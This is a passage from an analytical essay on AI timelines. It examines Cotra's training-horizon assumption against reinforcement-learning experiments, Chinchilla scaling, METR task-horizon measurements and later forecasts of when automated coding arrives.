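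One critic of the retrospective replied that the shift had already happened. Since late 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which use extra computation each time they run to work through a problem at length before answering. The critic estimated that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Another reader answered that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace larger training runs for long.

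Epoch AI's figures support the critic on the size of the change. The best score on its capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Alexander accepts that the trend changed in 2024 but thinks the change is too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Even so, the change means that training compute alone, whatever the horizon, has become a less complete guide to what models can do.

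The same critic attacked the idea that extreme anchors cancel out, using the example of an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance that the second coming abolishes work and a 10% chance that aliens arrive with new technology. The average might look sensible, but a government would be right to distrust the rest of the forecast. The comparison is a little unfair to the medium scenario, which does not use the evolution anchor and draws on measurements of real networks. It applies better to the scenario's horizon, for which Cotra had no measurements.

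Daniel Kokotajlo has since recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he believed and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should trust a method that can just as easily give 2030 as 2050, and suggested that people start with an intuition and look for inputs to fit it. Kokotajlo agreed that this often happens, but said that working with the model had changed his own intuitions.

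## Whether training data must grow in proportion to the horizon

The differences in training compute between the short, medium and long scenarios come entirely from the assumption in Cotra's training formula that data needs grow in direct proportion to the horizon. If data needs grew with the square root of the horizon instead, the midpoint of the long scenario would require a thousand times as much compute as the midpoint of the short one, rather than a million times as much. If they grew exponentially, nobody could ever afford the compute for long-horizon training.

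Cotra expected training data to grow in proportion to the horizon because she defined the horizon as the data needed to judge one small change to the model. If each change takes twice as much data to judge, the whole of training should take about twice as much. She expected a clean artificial case to show this, such as an Atari game with a blank screen inserted after every frame. The model would have to process twice as many frames to see the same amount of play, so training would take twice the computation.

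One reader of the draft asked why the relationship should be linear rather than logarithmic or exponential. Cotra agreed that this mattered a great deal. Her doubts about it had led her to give more weight both to the short scenario and to the possibility that training would take more computation than any of the anchors implied.

### Noise and the horizon

Reinforcement learning theory gives some support to a linear relationship. A typical algorithm uses a batch of attempts to estimate how each parameter should change. Suppose it credits each action with all the reward that arrives over the next h steps. Most of that reward depends on other actions and on luck. If the rewards are independent, the variance of their sum is h times the variance of a single reward, while the action's effect stays the same size. Averaging over n samples divides the variance by n, so the algorithm needs about h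 times as many samples for an equally reliable estimate. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* gives this growing variance as the main reason that longer tasks need proportionally more samples.

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) tested the idea with a simple task. A model classifies an image of a handwritten digit and immediately receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The next digit is chosen at random, regardless of the answer, so the task has a natural horizon of one step.

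The researchers lengthened the horizon artificially by having the algorithm credit each reward to all the earlier answers as well, with a weight that is multiplied by γ for each step back in time. They set γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), where h is the horizon, and ran separate experiments with h between 1 and 256.

- With h at 1, γ is 0, and each answer gets credit only for its own reward.
- With h at 3, γ is 0.5, so each answer also gets half the credit for the next digit, a quarter for the one after that, and so on.
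- With h at 256, γ is about 0.992, and each answer gets at least half the credit for each of the next 88 digits, none of which it influenced.

They trained networks ranging from 1/64 to 8 times the default size on about 34 million digits each, then counted how many digits each network needed to reach 99% accuracy.

Their theory predicted that the variance of the estimated improvement would be roughly Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2). Here Σ is the noise that the task has anyway, and Π measures the noise from giving credit to the wrong answers. When h is 1, the bracket is zero and only the first term remains. When h is large, the bracket is almost equal to h. The number of samples should therefore be a fixed part plus a part proportional to the horizon:

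Samples = A + B × h

The results followed this line closely, though less so for short horizons and large networks. At very short horizons, the number of samples fell as h rose. Hilton and colleagues suspected that poorly tuned training settings caused this.

### When the fixed part matters

Cotra's assumption therefore holds at long horizons, where B × h is much larger than A. At shorter horizons, doubling h may hardly change the total. In an invented example, one task needs 10,000 samples plus 1,000 for each step of horizon, and another needs a billion plus 1,000 for each step. One step lasts one subjective second, and the horizons are the midpoints of Cotra's scenarios.

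| Horizon | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds | 42,000 samples | 1.00 billion samples |
| 8.8 hours | 32 million samples | 1.03 billion samples |
| 1 year | 32 billion samples | 33 billion samples |

In the first task, the amount of data needed depends almost entirely on the horizon, and moving from the short midpoint to the medium one multiplies it by about 750. In the second task, the same move adds only 3%, and the part that grows with the horizon does not equal the fixed part until the horizon reaches a million seconds. The long scenario in this task needs 33 times as much data as the short one. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a 33-fold difference delays transformative AI by about a year and a half, compared with nearly six years for a millionfold one.

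A large fixed part seems plausible for work such as scientific research, because a model would have to learn a lot of mathematics, programming and background knowledge even if somebody corrected it after every step. But nobody has measured A and B for this kind of work. Hilton and colleagues were unsure whether the fixed part is negligible for any realistic task.

They also trained models on several video games. A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on a one-against-one version of Dota 2 as on the digit task with a horizon of one. They thought Dota's longer horizon was a plausible explanation. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in training comes from the horizon.

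The digit task is also much easier than most long tasks in that the model can earn a reward at every step, and even random guesses are right a tenth of the time. A model learning to run a company or prove a theorem might get a single reward at the end, and early in training it might never earn one. Hilton and colleagues did not study sparse rewards or the exploration they require. The fixed part means that long-horizon training needs less data than Cotra assumed, but sparse rewards could greatly increase the amount needed.

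### Rewards that come only at the end

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time, and earns a reward only if every step is right. It completes 59% of five-step tasks, but only about one in 190 tasks of 50 steps and about one in 38,000 tasks of 100 steps. Every failed attempt scores zero, which gives the algorithm no information about which attempts nearly succeeded.

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) calculated in *H1* that the ratio of signal to noise in a training batch is proportional to the number of attempts times the chance of success. Since the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the length of the task, the batch has to grow exponentially to keep the ratio constant. If no other factor mattered, Cotra's formula would be far too optimistic about the medium and long scenarios.

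They also analysed two remedies. One is to reward each correct step. The other is a curriculum in which the model practises one-step tasks until it is reliable, then two-step tasks, and so on. At each stage the model usually reaches the new step, so it gets useful feedback there. With either remedy, the batch only has to grow in proportion to task length.

The total training a curriculum requires can still grow faster than that. A task twice as long has twice as many stages, so if every stage took the same number of updates, the total number of attempts would grow with the square of the length. But the analysis assumes that training on short tasks never improves the skills specific to longer ones. That is pessimistic, because it probably improves some of them.

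The researchers tried this on a language model with three billion parameters, using chains of school mathematics problems. In one chain, the answer to a problem about a babysitter's pay sets the price of a wallet in the next problem, and the model receives a reward only for the final answer. The table compares the original model with two others trained with equal amounts of computation.

| Model | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
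|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Trained only on chains of five | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| Trained on a curriculum from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

Training directly on the longest chains made the model worse at them, while the curriculum nearly tripled its score. Five linked problems are still a very short task, and 9.8% is a low score, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism more than it shows what frontier models would need.

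The original model's scores also show that long tasks require more than the ability to solve single problems. The model solved 82.8% of single problems, so it would have solved about 68.5% of pairs if its mistakes had been independent, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues think the missing skill is keeping track of intermediate results, and they found that more practice on single problems hardly improved it. This counts against the most optimistic version of the short-horizon view, in which a model that becomes good enough at short steps can manage long tasks without practising them.

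However, the model may not need many long examples. Motwani and colleagues replaced some of the long chains with short ones and got almost the same accuracy, but only by training for longer, on more tokens in total. A curriculum with few long examples can therefore overcome a shortage of long data without saving any computation, which is the quantity Cotra's formula estimates.

### Experiments that vary the length of the task

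A long task usually differs from a short one in more than length. It may also require more knowledge or harder reasoning, either of which would raise the amount of data needed. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) separated length from difficulty by building tasks that had the same rules and required the same kind of reasoning, and differed only in how many actions an agent had to take. Increasing length alone made training severely unstable. The agents had trouble finding successful sequences of actions, and the algorithm had trouble assigning credit to the right ones.

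*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* shortened tasks by giving agents higher-level actions that combine several steps and by dividing the overall goal into subgoals. According to the paper's plain-language summary, both changes made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained on shortened tasks could often handle longer versions without further training.

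This study measured stability and final performance, not the number of samples needed, so it can't confirm or refute a linear relationship between horizon and training data. It suggests that the number of decisions matters more than the time they take. Cotra measures the horizon in subjective seconds, but an agent that makes ten large decisions in a day may be easier to train than one that makes a thousand clicks in ten minutes.

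Robotics-style control tasks give similar results. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) studied algorithms that learn from a fixed record of past experience. Standard methods failed on complex long tasks even with larger networks and a billion recorded steps. The paper identified the horizon as the main obstacle and reported better results from shortening it, partly by having one part of the system choose subgoals and another carry them out. With the standard methods, adding data in proportion to the horizon would not have been enough.

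Skills do not always carry over from short tasks to long ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small language model learned from examples to complete four-action workflows perfectly, but it completed only 25% of eight-action workflows and none with sixteen. Even when given a correct history at each step, it chose correctly after the fourth action 69% of the time in the eight-action workflows and 50% in the sixteen-action ones. At 69% per action, it would get all four remaining actions right about 22% of the time, close to the measured 25%, and at 50% it would almost never get all twelve right.

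Models could learn the longer workflows when they trained on them directly. In some of these runs, each model saw the same 800 actions, arranged as 200 workflows of four actions, 100 of eight or 50 of sixteen. These models learned by imitating correct actions, so they had feedback on every step, and their training horizon in Cotra's terms was short however long the workflow. The experiment also does not completely isolate the effect of length, because longer workflows required the model to keep track of more accumulated material.

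Other researchers have varied how many steps an agent may take during training. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), web agents with a limit of 20 steps learned slowly at first because it was hard to assign credit. On complicated sites that required exploration, they later overtook agents with shorter limits, but the limit made little difference on simpler sites. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a fixed limit of 50 steps helped on a benchmark of tasks that involve several apps, but made training unstable on a benchmark of calling software functions. A method that adjusted the limit during training did best on both, and at one point used 25% fewer tokens per training step than training with the fixed limit.

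Training on longer examples can teach bad habits. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes agents that learned to keep working after they had finished. On one text-editor task, an agent trained with an 8K horizon succeeded in five of eight attempts, while one trained with a 16K horizon succeeded in three and took nearly twice as many turns. Eight attempts are too few to say much about the success rates, but the failed runs clearly show the habit. On another task, the 16K agent often wrote a working program, then broke it while trying to fix a trivial formatting problem. The same persistence helped it on tasks where it had to recover from errors.

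### Whether anyone can measure the horizon

These experiments make it hard to treat the horizon as a fixed property of a task. The same Sudoku has a long horizon if the agent fills in one square at a time and a shorter one if it can combine moves. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* reached a similar conclusion in 2023. Its author thought a linear relationship might hold for direct training, where the model practises only the target task and gets no intermediate rewards. But developers rarely train models that way. They can do most of the training on short tasks by transferring skills from another task or using a curriculum. Applying the formula with the full length of the target task would then overestimate the computation needed.

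The author saw two ways to estimate a horizon and thought neither was good. One is to train models of many sizes on the task and fit a curve to the results. This takes so much money and care that perhaps only a handful of organisations could do it, and only for training methods that already exist. The other is to consider how quickly feedback arrives, which probably gives too high an estimate. Someone learning to run a company gets a lot of useful feedback well before the annual results, but nobody knows how to list all those shorter lessons or how much each one matters.

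*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests improving the estimate by dividing training into phases, each with its own horizon. Pretraining, for example, would have a horizon of one token, and later training on human ratings would have a longer one. The author had not tested this. In the meantime, the author recommended keeping a broad range of horizons, as Cotra had, but giving more weight to the shorter ones because researchers had often found ways to turn long problems into short ones.

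Cotra had described several such methods herself. Developers can collect a modest number of human judgements, train a small model to predict them, and use that model to reward a much larger one many times. They can also have a model take many short reasoning steps to reach a decision, then train it to produce the same decision directly. DeepMind used the same basic idea to train AlphaZero, a system that plays board games.

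Cotra also pointed out that a model does not always have to run for the whole horizon. An investment model might spend a day choosing a company and then wait five years to learn whether the choice was good. The developers would need enough computation to run the model for a day and to simulate the five years, and she expected the simulation to need much less. The formula assumes that the model runs for all five years, so it overstates the computation needed for a task like this. Without a simulation, though, the developers would still have to wait for the result.

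### The Chinchilla correction

In Cotra's formula, data needs also grow as P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters, but measurements of this exponent vary widely. Hilton and colleagues found that the best model size for a given training computation C grows as C^x, with x between about 0.4 and 0.8 in their games and digit tasks. Since computation is proportional to model size times data, the data then grows as P^(1/x − 1), which gives an exponent of 1.5 when x is 0.4 and 0.25 when x is 0.8.

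They warned against taking these figures literally, because small mistakes in the training settings can distort them. This has easily happened with language models. An early study put x at about 0.73, which implies that data needs grow only as P^0.37. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind repeated the measurement more carefully and found x to be about 0.5, so data should grow in direct proportion to model size. They tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on four times as much text as Gopher, which has 280 billion. The two used the same amount of computation, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

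This changes Cotra's exponent from 0.8 to 1. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* gives the resulting rule of thumb as 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the rule gives 6 × 10¹⁵ data points, about nine times Cotra's 6.5 × 10¹⁴. Epoch AI also found errors in one of DeepMind's three methods. That method's results had fitted the data poorly and disagreed with the other two methods and with the rule of thumb, so the correction casts little doubt on the exponent of 1.

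Nine times as much data requires nine times as much training computation in every scenario. Under Cotra's original assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms, developers would need between two and three more years to afford it. In a discussion titled *Training compute-optimal large language models*, readers also estimated a delay of a few years, but one of them pointed out that Chinchilla ought to bring transformative AI closer, because it showed developers how to get the same performance with less computation. It lengthens Cotra's forecast only because she fixed the size of the model by comparing it with the brain. Developers who follow the new rule can train a smaller model on more data, which her calculation doesn't allow.

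The correction multiplies all three scenarios by the same amount, so the ratios between them stay the same. It makes model size more important, because training computation now grows with the square of the FLOP per subjective second. A thousandfold longer horizon would be offset by a model that needs 32 times fewer operations than Cotra assumed, rather than the 46 times fewer needed before the correction.

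Uncertainty about the exponent could still affect the forecast greatly. One reader of Epoch AI's review used exponents from 0.3 to 1.6 and calculated that a transformative model might need anywhere from 10⁷ to 10²⁴ data points. That range of data requirements is too wide, because any plausible formula must match the data needs of existing models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Cotra's transformative model has about 1,700 times as many. If the formulas agree at GPT-3's size, exponents of 0.3 and 1.6 produce estimates for the transformative model that differ by a factor of about 16,000. This factor is large, but much smaller than the millionfold difference between the short and long scenarios if data grows in proportion to the horizon.

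## What success at longer tasks says about training horizons

Nobody has published a measurement of a leading model's training horizon, but since 2025 METR has measured how long a task such models can complete. Scott Alexander thinks the results rule out Cotra's short-horizon scenario, but one can also read them as evidence for it. Much of the disagreement comes from using "horizon" for different lengths of time.

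### Three lengths of time

The training horizon is the average amount of experience in one data point of training. The task horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the finished model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Episode length is the amount of experience in one attempt at a task during reinforcement learning.

Suppose a developer pretrains a language model on ten trillion data points of one subjective second each, then trains it on ten million programming exercises. In each exercise, the model reads and writes about 50,000 words before a program scores the result. At three or four words a second, an exercise lasts about four subjective hours, though fast hardware might finish it in half an hour. Afterwards the model can do half of the programming jobs that take a person a full working day, so its task horizon is eight hours. Its training horizon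 is only 1.01 seconds, because the exercises add 1.4 × 10¹¹ seconds of experience to the 10¹³ seconds of pretraining.

The episode in this example is shorter than the task because agents usually take fewer actions than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents often write a program in one go and look up less. They typically finish several times faster than a person, so an eight-hour task horizon does not mean an agent works for eight hours.

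The same training can also produce very different task horizons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other work, including driving and operating a computer. According to a later summary by METR, horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Since a model has only one training horizon, no fixed rule can convert a training horizon into a task horizon.

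### How METR measures task horizons

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). By early 2026, METR was using about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person between one second and 30 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A better example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals another fault.

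Each model attempts every task several times. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success, which METR writes in a form equivalent to:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% task horizon (the value of t at which the model has an even chance of success), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is about a tenth of the 50% horizon if β is 0.6. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 70 minutes.

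When the curve gives a model a 50% chance of success at a certain task length, the model rarely has even odds on each task of that length. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend from 2019 to late 2026

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a task horizon of roughly a second. METR initially estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since then. Growth has sped up. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

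| Model | Released | 50% task horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes | roughly half to double |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | roughly half to double |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The ranges widened because METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. In May 2026 it warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

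*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working week, and that horizons are still doubling every 3.6 months. If this estimate is as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6 was, the true figure could be anywhere from 18 to 220 hours, though testing on longer tasks should have narrowed that range. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she already considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

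The growth rate is more certain than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too long or too short by the typical difference between two people, individual horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In its own checks, METR found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

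Multiplying human time by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used a flexible curve to relate human time to difficulty for 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A burst of growth in the horizon can therefore mean that models have reached a range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

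### Test tasks and ordinary work

METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. An experienced member of staff might need much less time for the same work. Real jobs also involve other people, unclear goals and results that no program can score, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Results on METR's tasks may also overstate real-world performance because developers can use any task with automatic scoring for reinforcement learning. To avoid this, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the ones developers use for training.

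Records from inside the laboratories suggest that the gap is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on ordinary work at OpenAI and Google with Naam's estimates for the same models, which are based on METR's results. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

OpenAI's success rates for October were 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. As a rough check, fitting METR's curve to those two points gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 50% horizon is about one-eighteenth of the working week reported for Astra, and the 80% horizon is close to the roughly 12 minutes that Naam's figures imply for OpenAI. Two points are very little data, and the 80% figure is especially unreliable because a few impossible or badly described tasks would be enough to lower it.

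Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

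### Whether long tasks rule out the short scenario

Alexander writes in the Astral Codex Ten retrospective that models can do most tasks that take people seconds, are progressing through tasks that take hours, and have almost reached tasks that take a day. Since they are not yet AGI, he concludes that the anchor with a horizon of seconds is wrong. He also doubts that AGI needs a horizon of years, because people can divide most projects into shorter parts. For example, he suggests that the average employee of an AI lab may stay for less than a year, yet a succession of them does valuable work.

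Cotra defined the horizon by what happens in training, so his conclusion doesn't follow. Her short scenario means that a model of roughly brain size would become transformative after training on data points that average 32 seconds. The experiment that could refute this would take about 40 times as much effective compute as the largest training runs of 2026, and nobody has yet run it. His conclusion would follow if her horizon were a task horizon, because the short scenario would then mean that a model becomes transformative once it can do tasks lasting seconds or minutes, and models passed that point some time ago.

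Alexander's argument could still work if a model can only do tasks about as long as its training data points. A transformative model that had to manage month-long projects would then need month-long data points. However, METR's results count against this assumption. In 2025 the AI Futures Project guessed that training was about 90% next-token prediction, 9% simple programming problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. If that is roughly right, models were already doing tasks of an hour or two after training almost entirely on much shorter tasks.

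Under Cotra's definition, then, success at long tasks after mostly short-horizon training is evidence for the short-horizon view. Its strength depends on training details that developers seldom publish, including what such percentages measure. Suppose the data points in the three parts of the AI Futures Project's mixture last one second, ten minutes and eight hours. If the percentages are shares of the data points, the training horizon is nearly six minutes. If they are shares of the computation, it is only 1.1 seconds, because 1% of the computation covers very few eight-hour data points.

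The average can also stay short when a model gets a great deal of training on long tasks. If a developer used nine times as much computation on eight-hour episodes as on one-second pretraining, the training horizon would be only ten seconds. Reaching the medium range would take about a thousand times as much computation on the episodes as on pretraining. Placing a model in the medium scenario therefore requires evidence of how much computation its practice on long tasks took, which the next section covers, and not just evidence that the practice happened.

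The training horizon also depends on when feedback arrives within an episode. An eight-hour exercise with a useful score after every step is closer to many short data points than to one long one, so two developers could use episodes of the same length and have different training horizons.

A model may also do well on METR's tasks because it has practised similar ones many times, since they resemble the exercises that developers use in reinforcement learning. A cleaner test would be whether a model trained only on episodes of an hour or less could do unfamiliar day-long tasks. Even success on that test would leave some doubt about transformative work, because the tasks that models still do badly, such as choosing a research direction, often have slow or unclear feedback. People who expect medium or long horizons would predict this pattern too.

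### Feedback and length

If slow feedback is the main obstacle, models should be able to do very long tasks when feedback is quick. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that they can. For software engineering (SWE) jobs that are easy and cheap to check and require no new ideas, it estimates that 50% task horizons are around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. As of March 2026, the estimated 50% horizon for such jobs was between a month and several years of human work, if the agent could spend about as much as a person would cost. At 90% reliability, the horizon was much shorter.

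The agent writes a set of tests, then changes the program, runs the tests and fixes whatever fails. It can repeat this until its budget runs out. A bad decision does little harm because a test soon exposes it. This method works especially well for copying existing software, since the agent can compare its version with the original.

The author tried this on two software projects that would take between 3 and 30 person-years. In each, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work after an hour or two of written guidance from the author, but the code was poor and the agents needed reminders to keep going. They did much worse on an AI research problem where others had already found the easy improvements. They made between a few days' and just over a week's progress on it, and had trouble finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

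The twentyfold gap is one researcher's judgement from a handful of projects, and the same researcher thinks a gap of more than a hundredfold is plausible. Part of the gap may come from how people count tasks. A large program can consist of hundreds of features that hardly affect one another, and METR would count work that is easy to divide among people as many short tasks. But the projects required agents to build one working system, so the counting probably does not explain the whole gap.

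Models have an advantage on tasks that are easy to check, both because a developer can score their attempts automatically during training and because the finished model can check its own work and correct its mistakes. Redwood Research separates these two effects by considering tasks that a developer can score but the model cannot easily check. If scoring during training explained most of the advantage, models should do nearly as well on these tasks as on the ones they can check themselves. The author's impression is that they do much worse, and only slightly better than on tasks that nobody can check easily.

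The finding is therefore stronger evidence about feedback during use than about the training horizon. It does show that a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. An agent can spend the equivalent of a year on a program and learn every few minutes whether its last change worked, while someone choosing a research project may wait months to learn whether a single decision was right. The finding also suggests that a model may not need long training episodes for long tasks with frequent feedback, provided it has learned to test its work and recover from errors.

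### Forecasts built on task horizons

METR's task horizon gave forecasters a trend they could extend, unlike the training horizon. The AI Futures Project used Cotra's definition to explain why models were better at short tasks than at long ones, but used METR's for its *AI 2027* forecast. It traces METR's definition to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had described a "1-month AGI" as a system that does better on a task than most knowledgeable people given a month to do it.

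A forecast of this kind needs the present task horizon, its growth rate, and the horizon at which AI becomes capable enough. METR set that threshold at one working month, or 167 hours. Ngo had argued that a system with a one-month horizon could write large applications and make new scientific discoveries, and a month is about how long a new employee takes to become useful. In 2025, the long-run trend pointed to a one-month horizon in 2030, and the faster recent trend pointed to 2027. Astra's reported horizon of a working week is about two doublings short of a month, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would put the one-month horizon in the middle of 2027.

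The AI Futures Project forecast a different milestone, the arrival of AI that could program at least as well as the best people. It asked several forecasters what task horizon this would require. One gave an 80% range from 16 hours to two working years. The upper end of Eli Lifland's range was 1,200 years, because he was unsure how METR's tests related to real work and thought that a model might need a horizon of centuries on the tests to manage projects of a few months in practice.

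The range from 16 hours to 1,200 working years spans a factor of about 150,000. The midpoints of Cotra's short and long scenarios differ by a factor of a million, so the new input was nearly as uncertain as the old one. This uncertainty affects the date less if growth continues at its recent rate, because a factor of 150,000 is about 17 doublings, which would take a little over five years at 3.6 months each. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, they would take ten years.

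New evidence can also change the required horizon. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, which they define as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% task horizon it would need from three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, this change brings the date forward by about six months. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he also shortened the doubling time.

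The requirement is hard to specify for two reasons. First, a very long task horizon has no clear meaning. METR's tasks are self-contained, while a three-year project normally involves colleagues and a manager. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular guidance, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. Second, people are not a usable reference point. Under METR's formal definition, they had a horizon of only about an hour in its tests, because they tended to give up on hard tasks.

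The other reason is that growth may speed up as horizons lengthen. A person who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a ten-year one, so each doubling could be easier than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … months, which adds up to 40, so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years. If each takes 5% less time, the total is 80 months. If they all take four months, the horizon never becomes infinite. METR notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing the parameter for this effect can move the forecast date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

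In that model, the required task horizon sets how much effective compute developers need, as the training horizon does in Cotra's forecast. By August 2026 the model's creators were looking for a measure to replace task horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which task horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

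Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 in August, expected an Automated Coder when it reached 20, and assumed that the uplift minus one would double every five months. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. The present uplift is disputed. A METR study found a speed-up of as little as 1.04 times, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speed-up. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, starting from 1.04 gives early 2030 and starting from 4 gives autumn 2027. That range is much narrower than the one from 2028 to 2050, but the fourfold estimate comes from employees' impressions of their own work.

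In November the group turned to a measure of overall progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied most on METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as before, and calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. This forecast no longer depends mainly on the choice of task horizon, but its largest single piece of evidence is an assessment from which Anthropic removed much of the supporting data.

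## What training on longer tasks has cost since 2024

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train language models on longer and longer tasks. If the reward comes only at the end, longer attempts use more computation per reward, so Cotra's formula implies that this training should have come to need much more computation, and it has. Models have kept improving quickly even as reinforcement learning's share of training computation rose from about 1% for the first reasoning models to about half for at least one leading model by mid-2025.

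### How much a model can learn from one reward

Pretraining gives the model feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning on a mathematics problem, the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a program marks its answer right or wrong. That result carries at most one bit of information, which the algorithm has to spread over the whole attempt.

The result often carries much less than a bit. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel explained how the amount depends on the model's chance of success, p. A model that gave the true token a probability of p learns −log₂ p bits when it sees that token. A model that passes a test with probability p learns, on average, at most:

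Bits per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass/fail result provides an average of one bit of information when the chance of success is 50%, but only 0.08 bits when it is 1% or 99%. For an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, training on the correct next token provides 16.6 bits. If the model instead samples a token and the training signal is only whether that token is correct, the signal provides less than 0.0002 bits on average.

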